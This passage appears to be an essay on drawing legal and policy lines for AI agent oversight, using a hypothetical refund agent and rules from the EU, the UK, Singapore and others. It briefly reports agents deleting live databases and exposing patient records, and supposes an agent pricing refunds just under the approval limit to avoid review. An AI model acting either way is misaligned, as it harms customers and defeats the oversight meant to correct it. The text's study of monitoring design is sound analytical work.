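The choice of metric can create a jump, as Schaeffer found, but later research found jumps that it doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until that measure passed a certain point, even when scored with a continuous metric.

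A sudden increase in ability may not produce a sudden increase in use. One study of a company's pull requests covered a period that included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many people regarded as large advances in coding. The share of pull requests that the company attributed to AI rose most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5. But the researchers could not tell how much each generation of models had increased output, partly because the records didn't show which model a developer was using.

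### Steps that don't depend on a metric

An AI system's permissions can change in a single step even if its capability stays the same. On August 14, 2026, auto mode began handling approvals in new Claude Code sessions on several plans, unless users had chosen another setting.

That step followed a long, gradual shift in the same direction. According to Anthropic, by June 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For users who had already stopped checking, the new default may have added oversight. In the experiment with paid testers, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, though Willison points out that it let the other 11% through.

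Giving an agent a new tool also gives it a new permission. Stein calls the set of things an agent can do in the world its *action space*, and argues that the agent's tools define this space. For instance, ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive only if the user gives it a suitable tool, such as a dedicated connection or a browser with the password. Without tools for taking actions, a model prone to harmful mistakes can still mislead people, but it can't delete their files.

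The same is true of irreversible actions. Stein notes that agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do only because they had the tools. A better model might make such mistakes less often, but it couldn't take the records back. Reversibility is partly a matter of degree, since some actions are easier to repair than others, but every action has a moment after which people can only repair the damage. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls on its public API were irreversible, or about 8,000 calls.

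An agent's autonomy also changes in a step when it first hands work to another agent. Suppose the refund agent, which may pay up to $100, starts to pass claims for lost parcels to a courier company's agent, which may pay up to $500. If the retailer's limit no longer applies once a claim is passed on, a $400 payment that previously needed a clerk can now go out without one. Neither agent has become more capable, and the retailer hasn't raised its own limit. The number of claims passed on may then grow slowly, but the retailer has to decide which limit applies before it allows the first one.

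## Drawing lines in law and policy

Under the retailer's $100 limit, the agent pays a $99 refund claim on its own, while a $101 claim waits for a clerk, although the risk is practically the same. Legislators face the same problem with AI systems, because autonomy and influence vary by degree while a legal duty usually either applies or doesn't.

### Why rules need categories

Categories let people know in advance what a rule requires. A manager can plan her staffing around "a clerk must approve every refund of $100 or more". If the rule were "oversight must increase with the agent's influence", she would first need somebody to specify how much oversight each level of influence requires.

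Clear lines also help officials treat similar cases alike. Two inspectors who apply the $100 rule to the same payment log will reach the same result. If each instead judges how autonomous the agent seems, two shops with the same software could receive different orders.

Enforcement is also cheaper. A single payment of $100 or more without an approval in the log proves a violation. An auditor would need tests and probably expert witnesses to prove that clerks were not attentive enough.

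Courts also need categories to settle liability. A judge can vary the amount of compensation, but must first decide whether the retailer owes the customer anything.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

The legal scholar Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, distinguishes smooth laws from bumpy ones. Under a smooth law, a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the legal result, as a dimmer gradually brightens a room. Under a bumpy law, a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with a light switch. In Arkansas, for example, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. Sellers at 100 feet and 900 feet face the same increase, while a seller at 1,001 feet faces none.

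Speeding fines can be categorical or continuous. Under a flat fine of $100, a driver pays the same for going 1 mile per hour over the limit as for going 30 over. If the fine is $10 for each mile per hour over the limit, the driver pays $10 in the first case and $300 in the second.

A law can be smooth or bumpy regardless of how precise it is. A ban on driving above sixty miles per hour is a precise rule and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a general standard, but either could carry a flat fine or a graduated one. The Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague and the retailer's limit is exact, yet both are bumpy because a weapon or a payment either complies or doesn't.

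Kolber argues that criminal law is bumpier than it needs to be, so people who are almost equally to blame can get very different sentences. He accepts that bumpy laws can still be worthwhile if they save court time, limit officials' discretion or give people clear notice.

Some laws have replaced sharp cutoffs with gradual scales. As Kolber (2021) describes in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, many American jurisdictions once denied compensation to accident victims who were even slightly at fault. Most now reduce the compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the blame. A victim who lost $1,000 and was 10% responsible would have received nothing under the old rule but could receive $900 under the new one. Courts could divide the cost of an AI agent's mistake between the retailer and the developer in the same way.

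Approval requirements are harder to smooth. Suppose the retailer sent each claim to a clerk with a probability equal to its value divided by $200, and sent every claim of $200 or more. A $99 claim would have a 49.5% chance of review and a $101 claim a 50.5% chance. Since the average claim is $80, clerks would review at most 800 claims a day on average, which would take 20 hours at 90 seconds each. The retailer could staff that, but a clerk would still either review a claim or not, and two customers with identical $60 claims could be treated differently by chance.

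### When there is no natural boundary

Rejecting lines wherever the facts are continuous, as some critics of categories do, can lead to absurd results. If a clerk who spends 90 seconds on a claim reviews it properly, and taking away one second never makes a proper review improper, then taking away 85 seconds one at a time leaves a 5-second glance that still counts as a proper review.

Philosophers call this a *sorites* argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removes grains of sand one at a time. The conclusion is false at the refund desk, where clerks caught 80 of 100 planted errors in January but only 15 in June. So the repeated step must be false at some point, even if nobody can say at which second.

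Without a natural boundary, the exact position of a line will be somewhat arbitrary, but the two ends of the scale can still differ, and lawmakers can still have reason to treat them differently. Many countries treat people as adults at 18, although nobody matures overnight. The Defense Science Board may be right that autonomy is continuous, but that alone isn't a reason to abandon levels.

A good line needs a purpose. Kolber imagines a hundred women lined up by height and asks where "tall" begins. Nobody can answer sensibly without knowing whether the women need to reach a shelf or play professional basketball. A regulator who has to define "meaningful" human review has the same problem. If the purpose is to catch mistakes, she can test what share of them clerks catch at different review times. Suppose they catch 80% in 90 seconds, 78% in 60, 70% in 30 and 35% in 15. She could then defend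 a minimum between 30 and 60 seconds, but not one of 10.

A line can also move when a word changes its meaning. In *United States v. Watson*, the US Supreme Court relied on a common-law rule that let officers make arrests for felonies without a warrant. Kolber points out that "felony" now covers many more crimes than it once did. Kidnapping, for example, was a misdemeanor at common law. He grants that the distinction is easy for police officers to apply, but the Court did not explain why arrests without a warrant should have become so much more common. The scope of a law that relied on the phrase "human in the loop" could change in the same way, because people already use the phrase for anything from approving each action to trivial monitoring. Stating the test itself in the law, such as "no payment leaves before a person approves it", would be safer.

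The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* explains that legal rules can also expand through a series of small steps. If the retailer's manager raises the $100 limit by 10% every quarter, it reaches $214 after two years, although no single increase looks important. She would notice the drift if she compared each proposed limit with the original instead of the previous one.

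### Behavior just below the line

Any line gives people a reason to stay on the side that suits them. US federal law sets a minimum sentence of five years for trafficking 500 grams of cocaine and ten years for 5 kilograms. The blog post *Brackets Are a Bad Way to Regulate* objects that a trafficker who has passed one threshold has little reason to limit the amount until the next, and recommends replacing brackets with formulas. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that formulas suit only things that are continuous, since nobody can have 90% of a driving license revoked. That is a fair limit on the proposal, though courts can vary the length of a suspension.

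At the refund desk, a customer could split a $180 return into two $90 claims so that no clerk sees either. An agent under pressure to close claims quickly might offer $99 for a $120 coat. The manager can look for this by counting claims just below and just above the $100 limit. Suppose the desk received 40 claims a day between $90 and $100 and 36 between $100 and $110 before September, and 65 and 11 afterwards. The total hasn't changed, which suggests that about 25 claims a day have moved below the limit.

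Making the chance of review rise with a claim's value would weaken but not remove the incentive to split claims. A single $180 claim would have a 10% chance of avoiding review. If the customer split it into two $90 claims, each would have a 55% chance, so both would go unreviewed about 30% of the time. Under the $100 rule, splitting the claim raises the chance of avoiding review from zero to 100%. Random checks on smaller claims would also weaken the incentive.

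### What current rules turn on

Four current sets of rules draw their lines in different places:

| Rule | What determines which side a case is on | What changes at the line |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | Whether a significant decision is "solely" automated | The person gains a right against such decisions, with exceptions |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Whether the system's use counts as high-risk | The system must allow effective human oversight |
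| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whether an authorized self-driving feature is in control | The person in the driving seat stops answering for how the car drives |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | What the model can do, or might be able to do | The company must have stronger safeguards |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. The person must then have safeguards, which normally include the chance to contest the result and have a human intervene.

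The word "solely" left a gap when one company produced a score and another made the decision. In case C-634/21, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the German agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the applicant might have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the lender could not explain the score.

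In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling therefore depends on the score's actual role, not just on who formally refused the loan. It closed a gap in the law, but the new boundary is vague because the Court did not say what share of decisions must follow a score before a lender "draws strongly" on it.

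This reasoning would count against arrangement B (June) more than arrangement A (January), because in June the clerks followed 99% of the agent's recommendations after a few seconds. The comparison isn't exact, because the retailer both runs the agent and employs the clerks. A court would probably ask whether the clerks' involvement was real, not which company made the decision. An $80 refund is unlikely to affect anyone enough for Article 22 to apply, so the small claims in September (C) would probably fall outside it even though nobody reviews them.

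### Risk in the EU and monitoring on British roads

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which excludes very little. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 explain that the phrase rules out systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A program that produces a recommendation by itself can qualify even if a person typed in all the data. The refund agent would therefore count as an AI system in all three arrangements, and the definition doesn't rank them.

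The duties in the EU AI Act depend mainly on how a system is used. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must match "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Article 14 therefore either applies to a system or doesn't, but the amount of oversight it requires can vary by degree.

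The Act also exempts a system on the high-risk list from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people don't qualify. Like the SCHUFA ruling, the exemption depends on the role a system actually plays in the decision, and it gives developers a reason to describe their products as merely preparatory.

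These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), amendments that took effect in July moved their start dates to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. Ordinary retail refunds are not on the list, so Article 14 would not apply to the refund desk in any of its three arrangements.

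Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a car travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This line is close to the one between SAE's Levels 2 and 3, but it has direct legal consequences. While an authorized feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and a company must answer to the regulator for the feature's safety. If the car asks the person to take over, the immunity lasts until the end of a set warning period. The person remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and seat belts. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

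A similar rule at the refund desk would have freed the clerks from blame for small claims in September, when the agent officially took over those claims, but not in June. A driver who stops watching the road before the car is allowed to take over is still the driver, and the clerks would likewise have answered for every bad refund they approved in 5 seconds. Holding them responsible would be fair only if the retailer had given them enough time to check.

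### A capability that a developer can't rule out

AI developers also set lines for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

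On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model at that level. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

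The words "cannot rule out" put the burden of uncertainty on the developer. If duties began only once tests proved that a model was dangerous, a developer could delay them by testing less. The drawback is that some harmless models will face restrictions. This kind of line also depends on what a model can do rather than what it is permitted to do, and it leaves the company to choose the threshold, judge whether a model has reached it and revise the framework later.

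A retailer could apply the idea to its own tests. If clerks catch 55 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%. Because a true rate below 50% is still possible, the desk would not meet a rule that requires proof of good oversight, but it could continue under a rule that requires proof of bad oversight to stop it. The choice between these rules matters most for results near the 50% threshold.

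### Guidance from Singapore and the Bank of England

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, concludes that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. It instead recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Users might also set their own checkpoints, for example by requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

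IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending messages and making payments, which together would cover every refund. But it also describes arrangements where agents need approval only for payments above a set amount, as in September. The guidance can support either design, so a retailer still has to choose and justify its own line.

IMDA gives more specific advice on checking the reviewers. It recommends that companies track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. It rightly treats few changes as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and fast responses as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue. Both measures would have drawn attention to the refund desk in June. IMDA also recommends blocking actions by default when the approval system fails, including when no supervisor can be reached. If every clerk were ill, a payment would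 then wait instead of going out unchecked.

Permissions can have limits, as one of IMDA's case studies shows. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, needs approval to edit files, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval for a command can be permanent, though the agent may have to ask again if a later command looks similar but riskier.

The Bank of England is less specific. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, deputy governor Breeden (2026) doubted that people could realistically stay in the loop for everything agents do. She suggested finance may need more sophisticated rules for governance and accountability. For payments, she wants regulators and industry to work out how a customer can safely authorize an agent to make many transactions, and who is liable when one is wrong. For trading, she raised the possibility of market-wide limits or kill switches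 in case faulty AI models cause a crash.

Members of an expert group that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority had discussed similar problems in February. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some thought that keeping a human in the loop would become harder as firms used agents in work that directly affects markets. One warned against defining "human in the loop" differently in each sector, because AI companies sell to many sectors. Others worried that a kill switch for one system could also block payments elsewhere. These were the members' own views, not Bank policy.

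In a post on the Bank's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) proposed using financial infrastructure as a point of control over agents. This could make a line much harder to evade. If the retailer's bank rejected any payment of $100 or more without a clerk's approval, a faulty or manipulated agent could not ignore the limit.

### Categories that regulators can adjust

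Engin and Hand want to keep categories but define them by thresholds on measured scales, with regulators able to move the thresholds as systems and evidence change. For example, the EU's risk tiers could set minimum duties, and measurements could determine how much oversight a system needs within its tier. Engin supports this partly because developers keep updating AI systems, so one that a regulator approved last year may behave differently now.

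Their first analogy is body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters. Doctors call people overweight at 25 or above and obese at 30 or above. These thresholds are conventions, but they help doctors decide when to act.

The analogy supports the general idea but makes it look easier than it is. Anyone with a scale and a tape measure can check a body mass index, but authority, autonomy and accountability cannot yet be measured so easily. The index also misclassifies some muscular people as overweight. Override rates, which Engin and Hand suggest hospitals monitor, are a similarly convenient but imperfect measure.

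Engin and Hand also note that changes to the criteria for autism affected how many people received a diagnosis. Similarly, if a regulator lowered its threshold for "highly autonomous" systems, more systems could qualify even though none had changed. Publishing the original measurements would let people tell whether the systems had changed or only the threshold.

Credit scoring is a closer analogy. Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cutoff for a loan, often relaxing it when the economy grows and tightening it when it shrinks. Hand and colleagues found in the 1990s that lenders could also adjust the definition of a "good" customer. If a definition fits the lender's aims perfectly, it may be hard to predict who will meet it, and a slightly different definition may give better predictions. A regulator would similarly be tempted to define good oversight by something easy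 to measure, such as seconds per claim, instead of by whether clerks catch mistakes.

A lender that sets its cutoff badly loses its own money, whereas a retailer that relaxes its own oversight may pass some of the cost to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Any change to the retailer's threshold should therefore require an outsider's approval. Lenders also don't learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid, just as the retailer doesn't learn what a clerk would have found in small claims.

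Engin and Hand also acknowledge that adjustable rules create confusion if they change too often, and that the changes may reflect random variation instead of real change. A regulator could limit this by reviewing thresholds once a year and announcing changes several months ahead, except in emergencies. This would restore much of the notice that fixed rules provide, but the rules would again lag behind the technology.

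The burden of the test depends heavily on the size of the business. Reviewing 100 planted errors a month at 90 seconds each takes the retailer's clerks two and a half hours, and they have 60 hours available every day. A small shop with 20 claims a day would handle about 400 in a month of 20 working days, so 100 planted errors would add a quarter to its workload. It would need a smaller test, with a less certain result, or a simple approval rule.

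Manipulation may be the hardest problem. The retailer could plant obvious errors or tell the clerks when to expect them. Clerks could also catch every error by overturning every recommendation. An independent tester should therefore choose the errors and count how many correct recommendations the clerks overturn.

### Three rules for the refund agent

Suppose a regulator wants extra safeguards when an AI agent effectively decides refunds. The retailer must tell the customer that the agent decided, offer a free appeal to a person, and let an outside auditor check a sample of claims. The regulator could write the trigger in three ways:

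1. *Level rule*: "The safeguards apply to every class of claims that the agent handles at level 6 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The agent may not operate above level 7."
2. *Loop rule*: "The safeguards apply to every claim that the agent can pay before a clerk approves it."
3. *Measured rule*: "Each month, an independent tester plants 100 realistic errors, spread across small and large claims in proportion to their numbers. If people stop fewer than 50 before payment, or if no test takes place, the safeguards apply to all claims. They end once people stop at least 70 in each of two consecutive months and overturn no more than 2% of correct recommendations."

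The rules treat the two changes at the desk very differently:

| Rule | From A (January) to B (June) | From B (June) to C (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Level | No change, because every claim stays at level 5 | The safeguards begin for small claims, and the agent must report each payment |
| Loop | No change, because a clerk still approves every claim | The safeguards begin for small claims |
| Measured | The safeguards begin for all claims, because the number of errors stopped falls from 80 to 15 | No change, because people stop only about 12 errors |

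The level and loop rules give almost the same result. The level rule adds a duty to report, because at level 8 the agent would tell the clerks about a payment only if they asked. The loop rule is easier to explain and doesn't require knowledge of the scale. Both rules capture the change in September, when the clerks officially lost responsibility for the small claims, but not the nominal oversight in June.

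The measured rule has the opposite weakness. It detects the change in June but does not distinguish September from the months before it, although the clerks now check large claims carefully. About 85 of the 100 planted errors go into small claims that no clerk sees, and the clerks catch 12 of the other 15.

Testing the two classes separately would fix this. In September, the clerks would stop about 80 of 100 errors in large claims and none in small ones. The safeguards would end for large claims after two good months and continue for small ones. A regulator could save money by combining this with the loop rule. Claims without an approval step would always get the safeguards, and only claims with one would need a test. The combination is better than any of the three rules alone because it covers both the loss of an approval step and an approval step that no longer works.

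The regulator should still choose a measure that suits its purpose. A test of how many mistakes clerks catch shows whether their approval is a real check on the agent, so it suits a duty to tell customers who decides. It is less suitable for preventing losses, because it would require safeguards for an almost perfect agent if clerks missed half of its few mistakes. To prevent losses, the regulator could instead limit the share of all claims that end in an uncaught mistake, which was about 3% in January and 5.7% in June.

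### Separate lines for entering and leaving

The measured rule uses two thresholds so that small changes don't constantly switch the safeguards on and off. Similarly, a thermostat that starts the heating at 19 degrees and stops it at 21 won't keep switching when the temperature hovers around 20.

Suppose the clerks at another desk really catch half of all errors. With 100 planted errors, chance alone will often move the monthly result by five points or so. If the safeguards depended on a single line at 50, a typical half-year might go like this:

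| Month | Errors stopped | Single line at 50 | Separate lines at 50 and 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | Off | Off |
| 2 | 47 | On | On |
| 3 | 52 | Off | On |
| 4 | 46 | On | On |
| 5 | 54 | Off | On |
| 6 | 49 | On | On |

The single line changes the desk's status five times and the separate lines change it once, although the clerks' work is the same throughout. A desk with a true catch rate of 50% has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of reaching 70 in any one month, so it is very unlikely to lose the safeguards by luck.

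The gap also makes it harder for the retailer to escape the safeguards by changing how it counts. Weighting the September result by money instead of by claims would raise the measured share of mistakes that people stop from 12% to about 48%. Under a single line at 45%, the retailer could leave the safeguards by switching to that measure, even though no clerk sees 85% of its claims. An exit line at 70% would prevent this.

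Separate lines for imposing and lifting safeguards can treat equally accurate desks differently. Two desks that both catch 60% of errors can have different duties because one has fallen from 80% and the other has risen from 15%. A regulator can defend this for a while, since the second desk's recent record shows that its approvals can fail, but the defense weakens if both desks stay at 60% for years. The rule could let a desk apply after twelve months for a larger test, with 400 planted errors instead of 100, which would halve the uncertainty. If that test showed that the desk was reliably above 50%, the safeguards could end even if it scored below 70%.
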